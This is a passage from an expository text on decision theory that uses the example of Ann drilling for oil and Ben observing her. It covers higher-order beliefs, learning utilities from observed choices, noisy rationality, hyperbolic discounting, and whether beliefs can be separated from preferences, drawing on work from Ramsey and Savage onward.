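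A sign is much weaker evidence when it can have other causes. If Ben also sees lights from passing lorries on one in ten of the nights when Ann is not drilling, seeing lights raises his probability for oil to only 0.52.

### Does Ann expect Ben to draw this conclusion?

Ann may realise that her lights could give the test result away. Ben can put this into a formula, with his own stage 2 coming after he has looked for the lights:

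BelCond{Ann, 1, ≥ 0.3}(Bel{Ben, 2, ≥ 0.6}(Oil = yes) | Drill = yes)

The formula means that Ann, who has seen the test result, thinks there is a probability of at least 0.3 that, if she drills, Ben will give oil a probability of at least 0.6. CreateNode starts with the node for Ben's belief, which has the lights as its parent and is true when he sees them. It then computes how probable this belief is for Ann, given her test result and that she drills. If the lorries are left out, this probability is 0.5 after a positive test, so the formula is true. It would be false if Ann's threshold were 0.6 instead of 0.3.

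Milch and Koller ask whether the acting state expects the other state to find it out, and their question has the same form. The inner threshold, 0.9, sets how convincing the sign must be, and the outer one, 0.3, sets how likely it must be to appear. If the sign meets the inner threshold and its absence does not, the answer is yes whenever the acting state expects the sign to follow with a probability of at least 0.3.

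Ben can conclude less from Ann's drilling if he is unsure of her preferences. If he can see the rig clearly but thinks that a dry well may cost her only 2, her drilling raises his probability only to 0.498. Ann can work this out, so she knows that he won't reach 0.6 whatever she does. Even if a dry well would cost her 40 and her test was positive, she can't make him as confident as she is by drilling.

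After a negative test, Ann never drills if she would lose 40 by doing so. The condition "Drill = yes" then has probability zero for her, so the formula is automatically false. Ben therefore can't use it to ask what she thinks he would have concluded if she had drilled against her own interest, which someone considering a bluff has to think about.

### Why Ann never bluffs

Suppose Ann would gain 30 by buying Ben's plot. Ben can see whether she drills. He will sell only if she doesn't drill and he thinks the probability of oil is below 0.2. After a positive test, drilling is worth 25.9 to her.

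If Ben expects Ann to drill after every positive result, he takes her inaction as proof of a negative one. He then lowers his probability of oil to 0.051 and sells, so after a positive result Ann does better by leaving her land alone and buying his. But if Ben expects her to leave her land alone even after a positive result, he learns nothing from her inaction. His probability stays at 0.3 and he keeps his plot, so she does better by drilling.

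Milch and Koller's method first solves Ann's diagram and then uses the resulting rule to compute what Ben would conclude. This order makes sense only if her utility doesn't depend on his conclusions. In the example her utility does depend on them, because he acts on them by selling. Milch and Koller allow any number of agents to form beliefs about the decision-maker and one another, but only the decision-maker can make decisions in the model. They explain that with several decision-makers, maximising expected utility is not enough to determine what each will do, because the agents have no probability distributions over each other's actions. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) studies beliefs about beliefs in diagrams with several decision-makers.

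A modeller could keep a single decision-maker by making Ben's sale a chance node with a handwritten table, but the table can conflict with the belief computed for him. Suppose the table has him sell with probability 0.9 whenever Ann doesn't drill. Not drilling is then worth 27 to her after a positive test, so her derived rule is never to drill, and she deceives him every time. CreateNode computes Ben's belief from that same rule and gives him a probability of 0.3 for oil, at which he would refuse to sell.

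## How are preferences learned from many imperfect choices?

Suppose Ben sees Ann drill and later reads in her report that the test was negative. In his model she drills only after a positive result, so this combination has probability zero. To condition on it with Bayes' rule, he would have to divide zero by zero, so he can no longer get any probabilities from the network.

An observer who watches for long enough will almost certainly encounter this breakdown. If Ann departs from the derived rule once in twenty decisions on average, there is a 92 per cent chance that she will do so at least once in fifty. Adding a preference node may prevent the breakdown but lead the observer to a bad conclusion. If Ben had allowed for the possibility that a dry well would cost Ann only 2, he would now be certain of it, although she may have misread the report.

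Watching many choices also means Ben no longer needs to know Ann's utilities in advance, because he can look for utilities that explain what she does.

### From choices to inequalities

Suppose Ben knows that oil is worth 60 to Ann, but not the loss L that she would suffer from a dry well. If she gives oil a probability of p and drills, drilling must be at least as good for her as leaving the plot alone:

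60p − (1 − p)L ≥ 0

If she doesn't drill, the left-hand side must be zero or less. In general, an agent who observes o and picks action d over an alternative d′ reveals that

Σₓ P(x | o, d) U(x, d) − Σₓ P(x | o, d′) U(x, d′) ≥ 0,

and there is one such inequality for every alternative she passed over. Ben knows the probabilities, so the inequalities are linear in the unknown utilities.

Now suppose that he watches her decide about six plots with the same stakes but different chances of oil.

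| Ann's probability for oil | Her choice | What it implies about L | Range left for L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.659 | drill | at most 115.7 | 0 to 115.7 |
| 0.051 | don't drill | at least 3.2 | 3.2 to 115.7 |
| 0.50 | drill | at most 60 | 3.2 to 60 |
| 0.30 | don't drill | at least 25.7 | 25.7 to 60 |
| 0.45 | drill | at most 49.1 | 25.7 to 49.1 |
| 0.35 | don't drill | at least 32.3 | 32.3 to 49.1 |

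Only choices that Ben couldn't already predict narrow the range. If the last plot had been 90 per cent likely to have oil, her drilling there would have shown only that L was at most 540. If Ben didn't know that oil was worth 60 to her, he could learn only that a dry well was between 0.54 and 0.82 times as bad as oil was good, because doubling both utilities wouldn't change any of her choices.

When the agent makes several decisions in a row, the inequalities may stop being linear. If Ann can pay 5 for a test, her expected utility from paying is

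−5 + max(0, 16.2 − 0.14L) + max(0, 1.8 − 0.56L),

where the two maxima are her best responses to a positive and a negative report, weighted by the probabilities of those reports. If Ben has seen how she responds to each report, he can replace each maximum with the value of what she did. If he has seen her respond only to positive reports, the second maximum is still in the way.

*Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005) compares two ways of dealing with such gaps. An earlier method, FLUF, loosens the inequalities so that they allow the true utilities whatever the agent would have done in the unobserved cases. The paper's two new methods instead *impute* the missing decisions, filling them in from the observed ones. A wrong guess can conflict with other observations, but in the paper's experiments the new methods learned from fewer cases than FLUF and predicted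 strategies whose expected utility was closer to that of the agent's own.

### Correcting a model after a wrong prediction

Suryadi and Gmytrasiewicz (1999) suggested that an observer keep several influence diagrams of the same agent, each with a probability of being correct. A diagram becomes more probable when it predicts the agent's actions well. If none of them is likely to be correct, the observer modifies the capabilities, beliefs or preferences in one of them and adds the modified diagram to the set.

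Shahine and Banerjee, in *Player Modeling using Knowledge Transfer*, explain how two of these modifications work. The agent's capabilities are the options in its decision node. If the agent does something that isn't among them, the observer adds it. If the agent never takes an action the model recommends and consistently takes the next best one, the observer can delete the recommended action. For example, a company that never drills its most promising offshore plots may not have an offshore rig.

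For preferences, the method assumes that utility is a weighted sum of some features of the outcome, U = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The observer predicts the action with the highest expected utility and leaves the weights alone if the prediction is right. After a wrong prediction, each weight changes by

η × (expected xₖ from the action taken − expected xₖ from the action predicted),

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

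Suppose Ben starts with a weight of 60 for oil and −20 for a dry well. For a plot with a 0.3 chance of oil, he calculates that drilling is worth 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 20 = 4 to Ann and predicts that she will drill, but she doesn't. With η = 10, and leaving out a step that rescales the features, the weight for oil falls by 3 to 57 and the weight for a dry well falls by 7 to −27. Drilling is now worth −1.8, so Ben would predict Ann's choice correctly if she faced the same plot again.

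This procedure can continue after any choice, because a wrong prediction only moves the weights a little. But if the agent is inconsistent, the weights keep changing, and Ben has no measure of how uncertain he should be about them.

Shahine and Banerjee criticize the weights for being specific to one task. In a game where several predators surround their prey, the features include the distance to the prey, while in missile defence they are the damage a missile could do and the cost of intercepting it. Weights learned in one game may therefore be useless in the other, even for the same player. To address this, they separate each weight into a part that describes the player and a part that the observer can work out from the task. They report that models built this way carried over between the two games.

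An observer who only wants to predict an agent's choices could do so without inferring its utilities. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) mentions work that represents another agent as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed list of internal states and rules for moving between them. Learning such an automaton is NP-complete. The automaton also wouldn't help Ben predict how Ann would respond to a higher oil price, because it doesn't include her reasons for drilling.

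### A probability distribution over utilities

After watching Ann's six choices, Ben knows that her loss is between 32.3 and 49.1, but not how probable each value in that range is. *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001) starts with a prior probability distribution over utility functions and conditions it on the inequalities. The posterior is zero for every utility function that violates an inequality, and the others keep their relative probabilities.

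If Ben first thought that any loss from 0 to 120 was equally likely, he now thinks the same of any loss from 32.3 to 49.1. Suppose the next plot has a 0.43 chance of oil. Ann will drill it if her loss is below 45.3, so Ben expects her to drill with probability 0.77. FLUF selects a single utility function from those satisfying the inequalities. If Ben did this and chose the midpoint, 40.7, he would predict that she was certain to drill.

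With dozens of unknown utilities, he could estimate such a probability by drawing utility functions at random from the posterior and finding the fraction that favour drilling, since comparing two lengths would no longer work.

The prior can come from experience with other people. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in work first published in 2000, propose treating a person's utilities as random variables, just as decision analysts treat the facts that the person is uncertain about. An adviser can then use what is known about earlier clients and calculate whether another question about the new client's preferences is worth asking.

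Lei (2020) applies the same conditioning to influence diagrams whose structure and probabilities the observer already knows. If the unknown utility is a curve, the prior must cover every shape the curve might have. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points usually have similar heights. In its example, the options lie on a scale from 1 to 9, and the observed preferences determine which curves remain plausible. The method can also learn several curves at once to represent an agent who doesn't rank every pair of options.

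Two assumptions limit the use of inequalities. Hansen and colleagues, following Chajewska and colleagues, assume that the agent is not using a similar method to learn about the observer, because each could then keep revising its predictions of the other indefinitely. The second assumption is that the agent never makes a mistake. If Ann carelessly passes up a plot with a 0.5 chance of oil, her choice implies a loss of at least 60, but her earlier choices imply a loss of at most 49.1. Every value of L then has a probability of zero, and Ben has the same problem as when he read the negative report.

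### Choices that contradict each other

An observer who is willing to change all the utilities can always find some that fit an agent's choices. Suppose Ann drills a plot with a 0.35 chance of oil but does not drill one with a 0.5 chance. Ben knows neither her gain G from finding oil nor her loss L from finding none. The first choice implies that 0.35G ≥ 0.65L, and the second that L ≥ G. Together they give 0.35G ≥ 0.65G, which is possible only if G is zero or less. If neither number can be negative, both must be zero. Ann would then be indifferent between all outcomes, and Ben could not use these utilities to predict her choices because they fit anything she might do.

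Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, point out that behaviour is rarely consistent in real decision problems, and that when it is inconsistent, existing methods may find only a trivial utility function of this kind. They assume instead that the agent has a true utility function from which individual choices deviate at random. If a dry well normally costs Ann 40, she may have drilled on the first occasion because she felt unusually bold and acted as if it would cost her 30. On the second occasion, she may have been anxious and acted as if it would cost her 65. Ben can then explain both choices without concluding that she cares about nothing.

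One of Nielsen and Jensen's two algorithms learns from a whole batch of choices. The other updates its estimate as new choices come in, so it is better suited to an agent whose preferences change over time. In their tests, both approached the true utility function after very few observations. This result is encouraging for agents who deviate at random from one utility function, but an observer of a real person has no true function to check the estimate against.

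Contradictory choices can also result from a change of mind. If Ann has found a partner who will share her losses, Ben should rely on her recent choices and discount the old ones. If she only misread a report, her old choices are still as informative as before. Ben can't tell a lasting change from a slip by looking at two contradictory choices alone. Hansen and colleagues tested their methods on three kinds of conflicting behaviour, which they call drift, fluctuation and noise, and again found that imputing worked better than FLUF.

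### Making mistakes possible

It is often simpler to leave the utilities fixed and put the randomness into the choice. Under *noisy rationality*, the agent can take any available action, but actions with a higher expected utility are more likely:

P(d | o) = exp(β × EU(d | o)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′ | o))

The sum runs over all actions d′ available to the agent. If β is zero, the agent chooses completely at random, and as β increases, the agent comes closer to always picking the best action.

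After a positive test, drilling is worth 25.9 to Ann and not drilling is worth 0. With β = 0.05, she therefore drills with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05 × 25.9)) = 0.78. After a negative test, drilling is worth −34.9 and the same formula gives 0.15. Ben's probability for oil when he sees her drill is now

0.3 × (0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.15) / [0.3 × (0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.15) + 0.7 × (0.2 × 0.78 + 0.8 × 0.15)] = 0.53,

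where it was 0.66 when he assumed that she never made mistakes. How much he can learn from her depends on β:

| β | Ann drills after a positive test | Ann drills after a negative test | Ben's probability for oil if she drills | Ben's probability for oil if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
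| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

Every action now has a positive probability, so Ben can make sense of Ann's drilling after a negative test. Suppose again that there is a 0.25 chance that a dry well would cost her only 2. If so, she drills after a negative result with probability 0.51, compared with 0.15 if it would cost her 40. Seeing her drill raises Ben's probability for the smaller loss to 0.54. He treats her choice as evidence about her preferences, but allows that she may have made a mistake.

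The formula also solves the problem of ties. In the earlier example of an exact tie, Ann drills with probability 0.5 after a positive test. If oil is worth 14.1 to her instead of 14, that probability rises only to 0.501.

Ben combines many choices by multiplying their probabilities. In the two contradictory choices above, Ann drilled at 0.35 and held back at 0.5. If oil is worth 60, the joint probability of these choices is 0.16 for a loss of 20, 0.17 for a loss of 40, and 0.11 for a loss of 80. The pair is therefore weak evidence against a loss of 80 and barely distinguishes between losses of 20 and 40.

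Noise also affects earlier decisions if the agent foresees it. When Ann never makes mistakes, a test that costs 5 leaves her 5.6 better off on average. With β = 0.05, she sometimes ignores a positive report or drills despite a negative one, so she averages only 0.3 with the test. Without it, she sometimes drills blindly and averages −3.8. If she takes these later mistakes into account, she buys the test with a probability of only 0.55.

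β has no meaning apart from the scale of the utilities. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an observer can't learn both from choices alone and has to fix one of them.

The exponential formula is only one possibility. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) assumes that the probability of a decision is proportional to its expected utility. The paper defends this as a version of the principle that agents are more likely to choose what is better for them, but many other rules satisfy the same principle. The proportional rule's probabilities also depend on where the modeller sets the zero point for utility. If Ann's worst outcome, −40, becomes 0 and her best, 60, becomes 1, then after a positive test drilling is worth 0.66 and not drilling is worth 0.4, so she drills with a probability of 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.4)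 = 0.62. If the modeller instead sets the zero at −140, to leave room for a disaster that neither of her options could cause, the probability falls to 0.54. Moving the zero point makes no difference under the exponential rule, because only differences in expected utility matter.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Random mistakes tend to average out over many choices, but a bias pushes choices in the same direction every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats her errors as random noise will infer that she likes smoking more than she dislikes its effects. The model may correctly predict each time she smokes even though its estimate of her preferences is wrong.

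Evans and colleagues keep the exponential choice rule but let the agent have false beliefs and discount the future inconsistently. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, an agent divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a payment of 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55 today, so the agent prefers 100 dollars now. But 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44 today, while 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger payment. On the thirtieth day, the agent changes its mind and takes the 100 dollars.

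When an agent's ranking of her options changes over time, what she does depends on whether she foresees the change. A *naive* agent plans as though she will always rank her options as she does now, while a *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts her future choices. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice and Beth, who walk through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, who has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

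A simplified version with invented numbers shows how both routes can be evidence of the same preference. Suppose the doughnut is worth 10 and the café 18, with k = 1. The shop is three steps away and the café is four.

| Where she is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 / 4 = 2.5 | 18 / 5 = 3.6 |
| At the shop door | 10 / 1 = 10 | 18 / 2 = 9 |
| At the start, by a route of five steps that avoids the shop | not available | 18 / 6 = 3.0 |

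Alice expects 3.6 from the short route when she sets out, but she gives in at the door. Beth knows that she would give in too, so the short route is worth only 2.5 to her, and she takes the long one. An observer who believes Alice is naive can again derive inequalities from her walk. The café must be worth more than 12.5 to her, or she wouldn't have headed for it, and less than 20, or she wouldn't have stopped at the shop. An observer who didn't allow for inconsistent discounting would conclude that she wanted a doughnut, and would then have to explain why she didn't go to the nearer branch of the same chain, which is also on Evans and colleagues' map.

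The observer doesn't know in advance which agent he is watching. Evans and colleagues therefore describe a possible agent by her prior beliefs, her utilities, her discount rate k, her level of noise and her type. The type determines whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naive. Writing θ for the whole description,

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The model gives each numerical parameter a uniform prior between fixed limits and sums the probabilities over a grid of values. Under this model, Alice's route indicates that she is either naive or extremely noisy. Beth's route has more possible explanations. She may be avoiding temptation, but if a noodle shop on her way is closed and she might not know it, she may have been going there. High utility for noodles explains her route only if she also thought the shop was likely to be open.

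In another case, the same person ends up at a doughnut shop on two walks and at the café on one. A model without inconsistent discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of only 0.59 that she prefers the café, but this rises when they assign high noise levels a lower prior probability.

Evans and colleagues then tested whether people explain such walks in the same way. In a pilot study, participants wrote their own explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes. In the first experiment, 120 people rated four of the most common explanations for each route on a scale from 1 to 3. They had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's route and avoiding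 temptation for Beth's. Wanting variety, preferring doughnuts and enjoying a longer walk all scored lower. Evans and colleagues also report that the model reproduced the range of explanations people offered when the walks left a walker's preferences unclear.

Alice and Beth are fictional, so they have no real preferences to check the inferences against. The experiment supports the claim that these explanations are natural, and people have much practice explaining one another's behaviour. An observer still has to decide in advance which biases to include in the model. If Alice had gone into the shop to get out of the rain, an observer using a model with no variable for rain would probably have taken her visit as evidence of weak will.

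### Learning an attitude to risk

An observer who assumes that an agent only wants to maximize average profit can mistake caution for error. Suppose the 60 and −40 in Ann's example are amounts of money, and she turns down a plot with a 0.55 chance of oil, giving up an average profit of 15. She may have made a mistake, but if she keeps doing it, Ben should consider that she may dislike risk.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means learning an agent's rewards from its behaviour in a series of decisions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that most models for this task assume the agent maximises its average total reward and is therefore indifferent to risk. In their own model, the agent maximises the expected value of U(r₁ + … + rₙ), where the rewards r₁, …, rₙ describe the task and the function U describes the agent's attitude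 to risk. The agent is indifferent to risk if U is a straight line, *risk-averse* if U flattens out as the total rises, and *risk-seeking* if U gets steeper.

In this model, what the agent does next can depend on how much it has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli describe a choice between a certain 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the gamble only if they already have 1,000 euros from an earlier step. With even odds and a U equal to the square root of the total, the arithmetic bears this out:

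| Earned so far | Expected U of the certain 50 | Expected U of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 6.12 | the certain 50 |
| 1,000 | 32.40 | 32.77 | the gamble |

An observer who ignores past earnings would see a person choose differently in the same situation on different days, and might attribute the difference to noise.

Lazzati and Metelli focus on the case where the observer knows the rewards and must learn U. Their *feasible set* contains every U that makes the observed behaviour optimal, and it usually has many members. For Ann, let U(−40) = 0 and U(60) = 1. The expected utility of drilling then equals her probability for oil, and she drills when it exceeds U(0). If she were indifferent to risk, U(0) would be 0.4. If she turns down a plot at 0.55 but drills one at 0.66, U(0) must lie between 0.55 and 0.66, so she is risk-averse over this range. But Ben still knows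 almost nothing about U(30), because none of her choices could have left her with a profit of 30.

This matters when Ben wants to predict what Ann will do elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two functions in the same feasible set can lead to different predictions in a new environment if the rewards or the probabilities of moving from one state to another have changed. Watching the agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity. For example, Ben could watch Ann decide about smaller wells, where oil would bring her only 30. But if all her choices had certain outcomes, he could learn nothing about U, because the same actions would be best under any increasing function.

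Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms for learning U from a limited number of demonstrations. They prove that both are efficient and test them in small experiments, which they call a proof of concept. Both algorithms need the rewards as an input. When Ann turns down a plot at 0.55 and drills at 0.66, Ben can call her risk-averse only because he knows that a dry well costs her 40. If he didn't know this, he could explain the same choices by supposing that she was indifferent to risk and stood to lose between 73 and 116. Lazzati and Metelli consider learning the rewards and the attitude to risk together to be the most interesting and most challenging version of the problem, because it requires the fewest assumptions.

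## Can beliefs and preferences be told apart from choices?

Ben could narrow down Ann's loss from a dry well by watching her decide about six plots because he already knew how probable she thought oil was on each one. An observer who knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its utilities faces two difficulties. A choice shows only whether a probability is above or below a threshold, although watching more choices can help. Worse, different beliefs can lead to the same choices if the utilities differ in a way that compensates, and then watching more choices doesn't help. In that case the choices don't *identify* the agent's beliefs, meaning that more than one set of beliefs fits them.

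### Narrowing down a probability

Suppose Ben knows that oil is worth 60 to Ann and that a dry well costs her 40. When she drills, he learns only that she gives oil a probability of at least 0.4. In general, if oil is worth G to her and a dry well costs her L, she drills when her probability for oil is above

L / (G + L),

so Ben can learn more if the stakes change. In the following table, Ann has a positive test result, and a contractor offers her terms under which a dry well would cost different amounts.

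| Loss from a dry well | Threshold | Her choice | Range left for her probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.400 | drill | 0.400 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.625 | drill | 0.625 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.769 | don't drill | 0.625 to 0.769 |
| 120 | 0.667 | don't drill | 0.625 to 0.667 |

Her actual probability is 0.659, and with more offers Ben could get as close to it as he liked.

But he calculated every threshold from utilities he assumed. If oil were worth only 36 to Ann, and every loss hurt her 1.4 times as much as he assumes, the same four choices would imply a probability between 0.795 and 0.824 for her.

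### Different beliefs behind the same choices

There is a general recipe for finding such alternatives. Take an agent's probabilities P(x) and utilities U(x, d). Multiply the probability of each state x by a positive number cₓ, choosing these numbers so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. Then divide all the utilities in that state by the same cₓ. Expected utility multiplies each state's probability by a utility from the same state, so the numbers cancel:

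Σₓ [cₓ P(x)] × [U(x, d) / cₓ] = Σₓ P(x) × U(x, d)

To raise Ann's prior for oil from 0.3 to 0.5, we multiply it by 5/3 and multiply the probability of no oil by 5/7. Her gain from oil falls from 60 to 36, and her loss from a dry well rises from 40 to 56.

The argument also covers what she does after seeing the test, as long as the test's error rates stay the same and drilling doesn't change whether there is oil. By Bayes' rule, the new expected utility of action d after observation o is

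EU′(d | o) = Σₓ [U(x, d) / cₓ] × [cₓ P(x) P(o | x) / P′(o)] = EU(d | o) × P(o) / P′(o),

where P′(o) is the new probability of o. The factor P(o) / P′(o) is the same for every action, so it can't change which one is best.

| | Original account | Reweighted account |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's prior for oil | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Utility of drilling with oil | +60 | +36 |
| Utility of drilling without oil | −40 | −56 |
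| Her probability for oil after a positive test | 0.659 | 0.818 |
| Her probability for oil after a negative test | 0.051 | 0.111 |
| Expected utility of drilling after a positive test | 25.9 | 19.3 |
| Expected utility of drilling after a negative test | −34.9 | −45.8 |
| Her rule | drill only after a positive test | drill only after a positive test |

In both accounts, paying 5 for the test still leaves her 5.6 better off on average, so she buys it.

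Ann's beliefs, however, differ between the two accounts. The formula Bel{Ann, 1, ≥ 0.8}(Oil = yes) is true after a positive test in the reweighted account, but false in the original account whatever the test shows. Ben therefore can't tell from her drilling whether she is at least 80 per cent sure there is oil.

Ann's rule stays the same for any prior p between 0 and 1, not just 0.5, if the gain is 18/p and the loss is 28/(1 − p). After a positive test, she gives oil a probability of 0.33 if her prior is 0.1 and 0.98 if it is 0.9.

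Ben could give each of the two accounts a probability, as he did with her possible losses, but updating on her choices by Bayes' rule would never change the odds between them, because both accounts make those choices equally likely. If he starts by thinking the original account is nine times as likely as the reweighted one, he will still think so after seeing a thousand choices.

### What mistakes can add

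If Ann never makes mistakes, her choice between drilling and doing nothing depends only on the sign of drilling's expected utility. Under noisy rationality it also depends on the size, which differs between the two accounts. With β = 0.05, she drills after a positive test with probability 0.78 in the original account and 0.72 in the reweighted one. After a negative test, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.09. Ben could tell the two accounts apart by watching her often enough.

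But this difference depends entirely on how the noise works. If β in the reweighted account is 0.067 after a positive test and 0.038 after a negative one, perhaps because Ann pays more attention when the news is good, her rates are again 0.78 and 0.15. Ann might instead choose a complete rule before the result arrives, with probability proportional to exp(β × the rule's expected utility). Reweighting leaves the expected utility of every complete rule unchanged, so the two accounts then predict exactly the same choice probabilities, even with a single β.

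Even if Ben is right that β is always the same and enters as he assumes, two drilling rates aren't enough. He has three unknowns: her prior, β times her gain, and β times her loss. Once he picks a prior, the two rates give him two linear equations that he can solve for the other two unknowns. All the rows below have β = 0.05 and produce rates of 0.78 after a positive test and 0.15 after a negative one.

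| Prior for oil | Gain from oil | Loss from a dry well | Probability for oil after a positive test | How often she would drill with no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 38.6 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

The last column shows that Ben could tell these rows apart by also watching what Ann does without a test. But a slightly different β in that situation would be enough to mislead him, and he has no independent way to check β.

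### Ramsey's coin and Savage's prizes

In his 1926 paper, Ramsey gets around the problem by measuring the utilities first, using a chance event that the agent doesn't care about in itself. Suppose Ann is indifferent between winning a prize if a coin lands heads and winning it if the coin lands tails. She then gives heads a probability of one half, and Ben can use bets on the coin to compare her utilities. Once he has them, he can measure her belief in any other proposition q. If she is indifferent between an outcome worth b for certain and a bet that gives her an outcome worth a if q is true and one worth c if q is false, her probability for q is (b − c) / (a − c).

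Offering Ann a bet on a fair coin would distinguish the two accounts. Heads would give her everything that a successful well would, and tails everything that a dry one would. The bet is worth (60 − 40) / 2 = 10 in the original account, so she would accept it, but (36 − 56) / 2 = −10 in the reweighted account, so she would decline.

Ben measures Ann's utilities with bets on a coin, which can change how much money she has but not whether there is oil. If a dry well would also ruin her reputation as a geologist, it would be worse for her than losing the same amount on a coin toss, so the utilities Ben measures won't apply to her drilling. Describing the outcomes more fully doesn't solve this, because a complete description of a dry well includes the absence of oil, and no bet can deliver that outcome on condition that there is oil.

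Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives probabilities and utilities together from preferences over *acts*, without needing a coin. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, place their own work among the models that followed Savage in this approach. An act assigns an outcome to every state, as drilling does. If Ann would rather bet on oil in her field than on oil in her neighbour's, with a prize of 100 dollars either way, she thinks oil is more probable in hers. Savage's axioms require, among other things, that she can rank all acts consistently, that the state doesn't affect how she ranks the prizes, and that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event she would rather bet on. An agent who satisfies all his axioms behaves as if she maximised expected utility, with a unique probability distribution and utilities that are unique apart from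 their scale and zero point.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that Savage's theorem requires the agent's ranking of all its possible actions, whereas its behaviour shows only the one it prefers most. They add that beliefs and utilities can sometimes be fitted even to an agent that acts purely at random, so the fit doesn't show what the agent has learned.

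Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only if we also assume that a prize has the same utility in every state, and no choice of Ann's can confirm this. His axioms require her to rank prizes in the same order whether or not there is oil, but they allow a prize's utility to differ between the two cases. In the reweighted account, 100 dollars is worth less to her if there is oil and more if there isn't, but she prefers it to nothing either way, so she satisfies the axioms.

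Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this criticism in 1990 with an example about dollars and yen. A similar one works for Ann. Suppose her field is so large that finding oil would double the value of the local currency, the crown, from 50 cents to a dollar. After a positive test, she is indifferent between winning a dollar if there is oil and a 0.66 chance of winning a dollar whether or not there is oil. If Ben offers her crowns instead, any crown she wins by betting on oil is worth a dollar. She is then indifferent between that bet and a chance of 0.659 / (0.659 + 0.341 × 0.5), or 0.79, of winning a crown whether or not there is oil. Her choices satisfy Savage's axioms in both currencies. Ben infers that her probability of oil is 0.66 if he assumes that the utility of a dollar doesn't depend on whether there is oil, and 0.79 if he assumes this of a crown.

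### When a prize is worth more in one state than in another

A utility is *state-dependent* if the same prize has different utilities in different states. This is common. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, and the same sum of money may be worth more or less to someone after they fall seriously ill. For such preferences, requiring the utility to be the same in every state can lead us to attribute the wrong beliefs to the agent, so the requirement is more than a convention.

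Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, let utility depend on the state and replace the missing assumption with further information. They use the agent's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require her actual preferences to be consistent with these. For example, Ben could ask Ann whether she would drill if the chance of oil were one half. As with the coin, she would say yes in the original account and no in the reweighted one. This time the outcomes include the oil itself, so her answer also reflects her worries about her reputation.

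According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 system doesn't guarantee a unique result because it relies on an arbitrary hypothetical distribution, whereas a system that Karni and Schmeidler had originally designed does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises Karni and Schmeidler's system. The agent has one preference relation over acts and another over *state-prize lotteries*, which assign probabilities to combinations such as "oil and a well" or "no oil and a well". Both relations satisfy the usual axioms for expected utility, and they agree about the prizes within any one state. Because the lotteries have stated probabilities, the agent's preferences over them reveal how her utilities in different states compare, and her preferences over acts then reveal her beliefs. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective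 Probabilities* (1991), Karni and Schmeidler also looked for axioms for event-dependent preferences within Savage's own framework.

All this requires Ann to rank options that nobody can offer her. She can't choose a lottery in which there is oil under her field with probability one half, because the oil is either there or not. Ben has to rely on what she says she would prefer, but people may not know how they would choose.

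Ben could look for a real situation that comes close. Suppose a licensing office has surveyed a hundred plots and gives Ann one of them at random, after announcing how many have oil. If she drills only when the announced share is above 40 per cent, her loss seems to be two thirds of her gain, as in the original account. But this assumes that she believes the announcement. In the reweighted account her threshold is 0.61, and she would behave the same way if she took an announced 40 per cent to mean 61 per cent, so Ben has replaced an assumption about her utilities with one about her beliefs.

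### Side bets and reports

If Ann's preferences make the result hard to interpret, Ben might offer her a separate bet on the oil. After a positive test, he would pay her 30 if there is oil, and she would pay him 70 if there is none. The bet is worth taking if she gives oil a probability above 0.7. With a probability of 0.659, as in the original account, she would lose 4.1 on average and should decline. With 0.818, as in the reweighted account, she would gain 11.8 on average and should accept.

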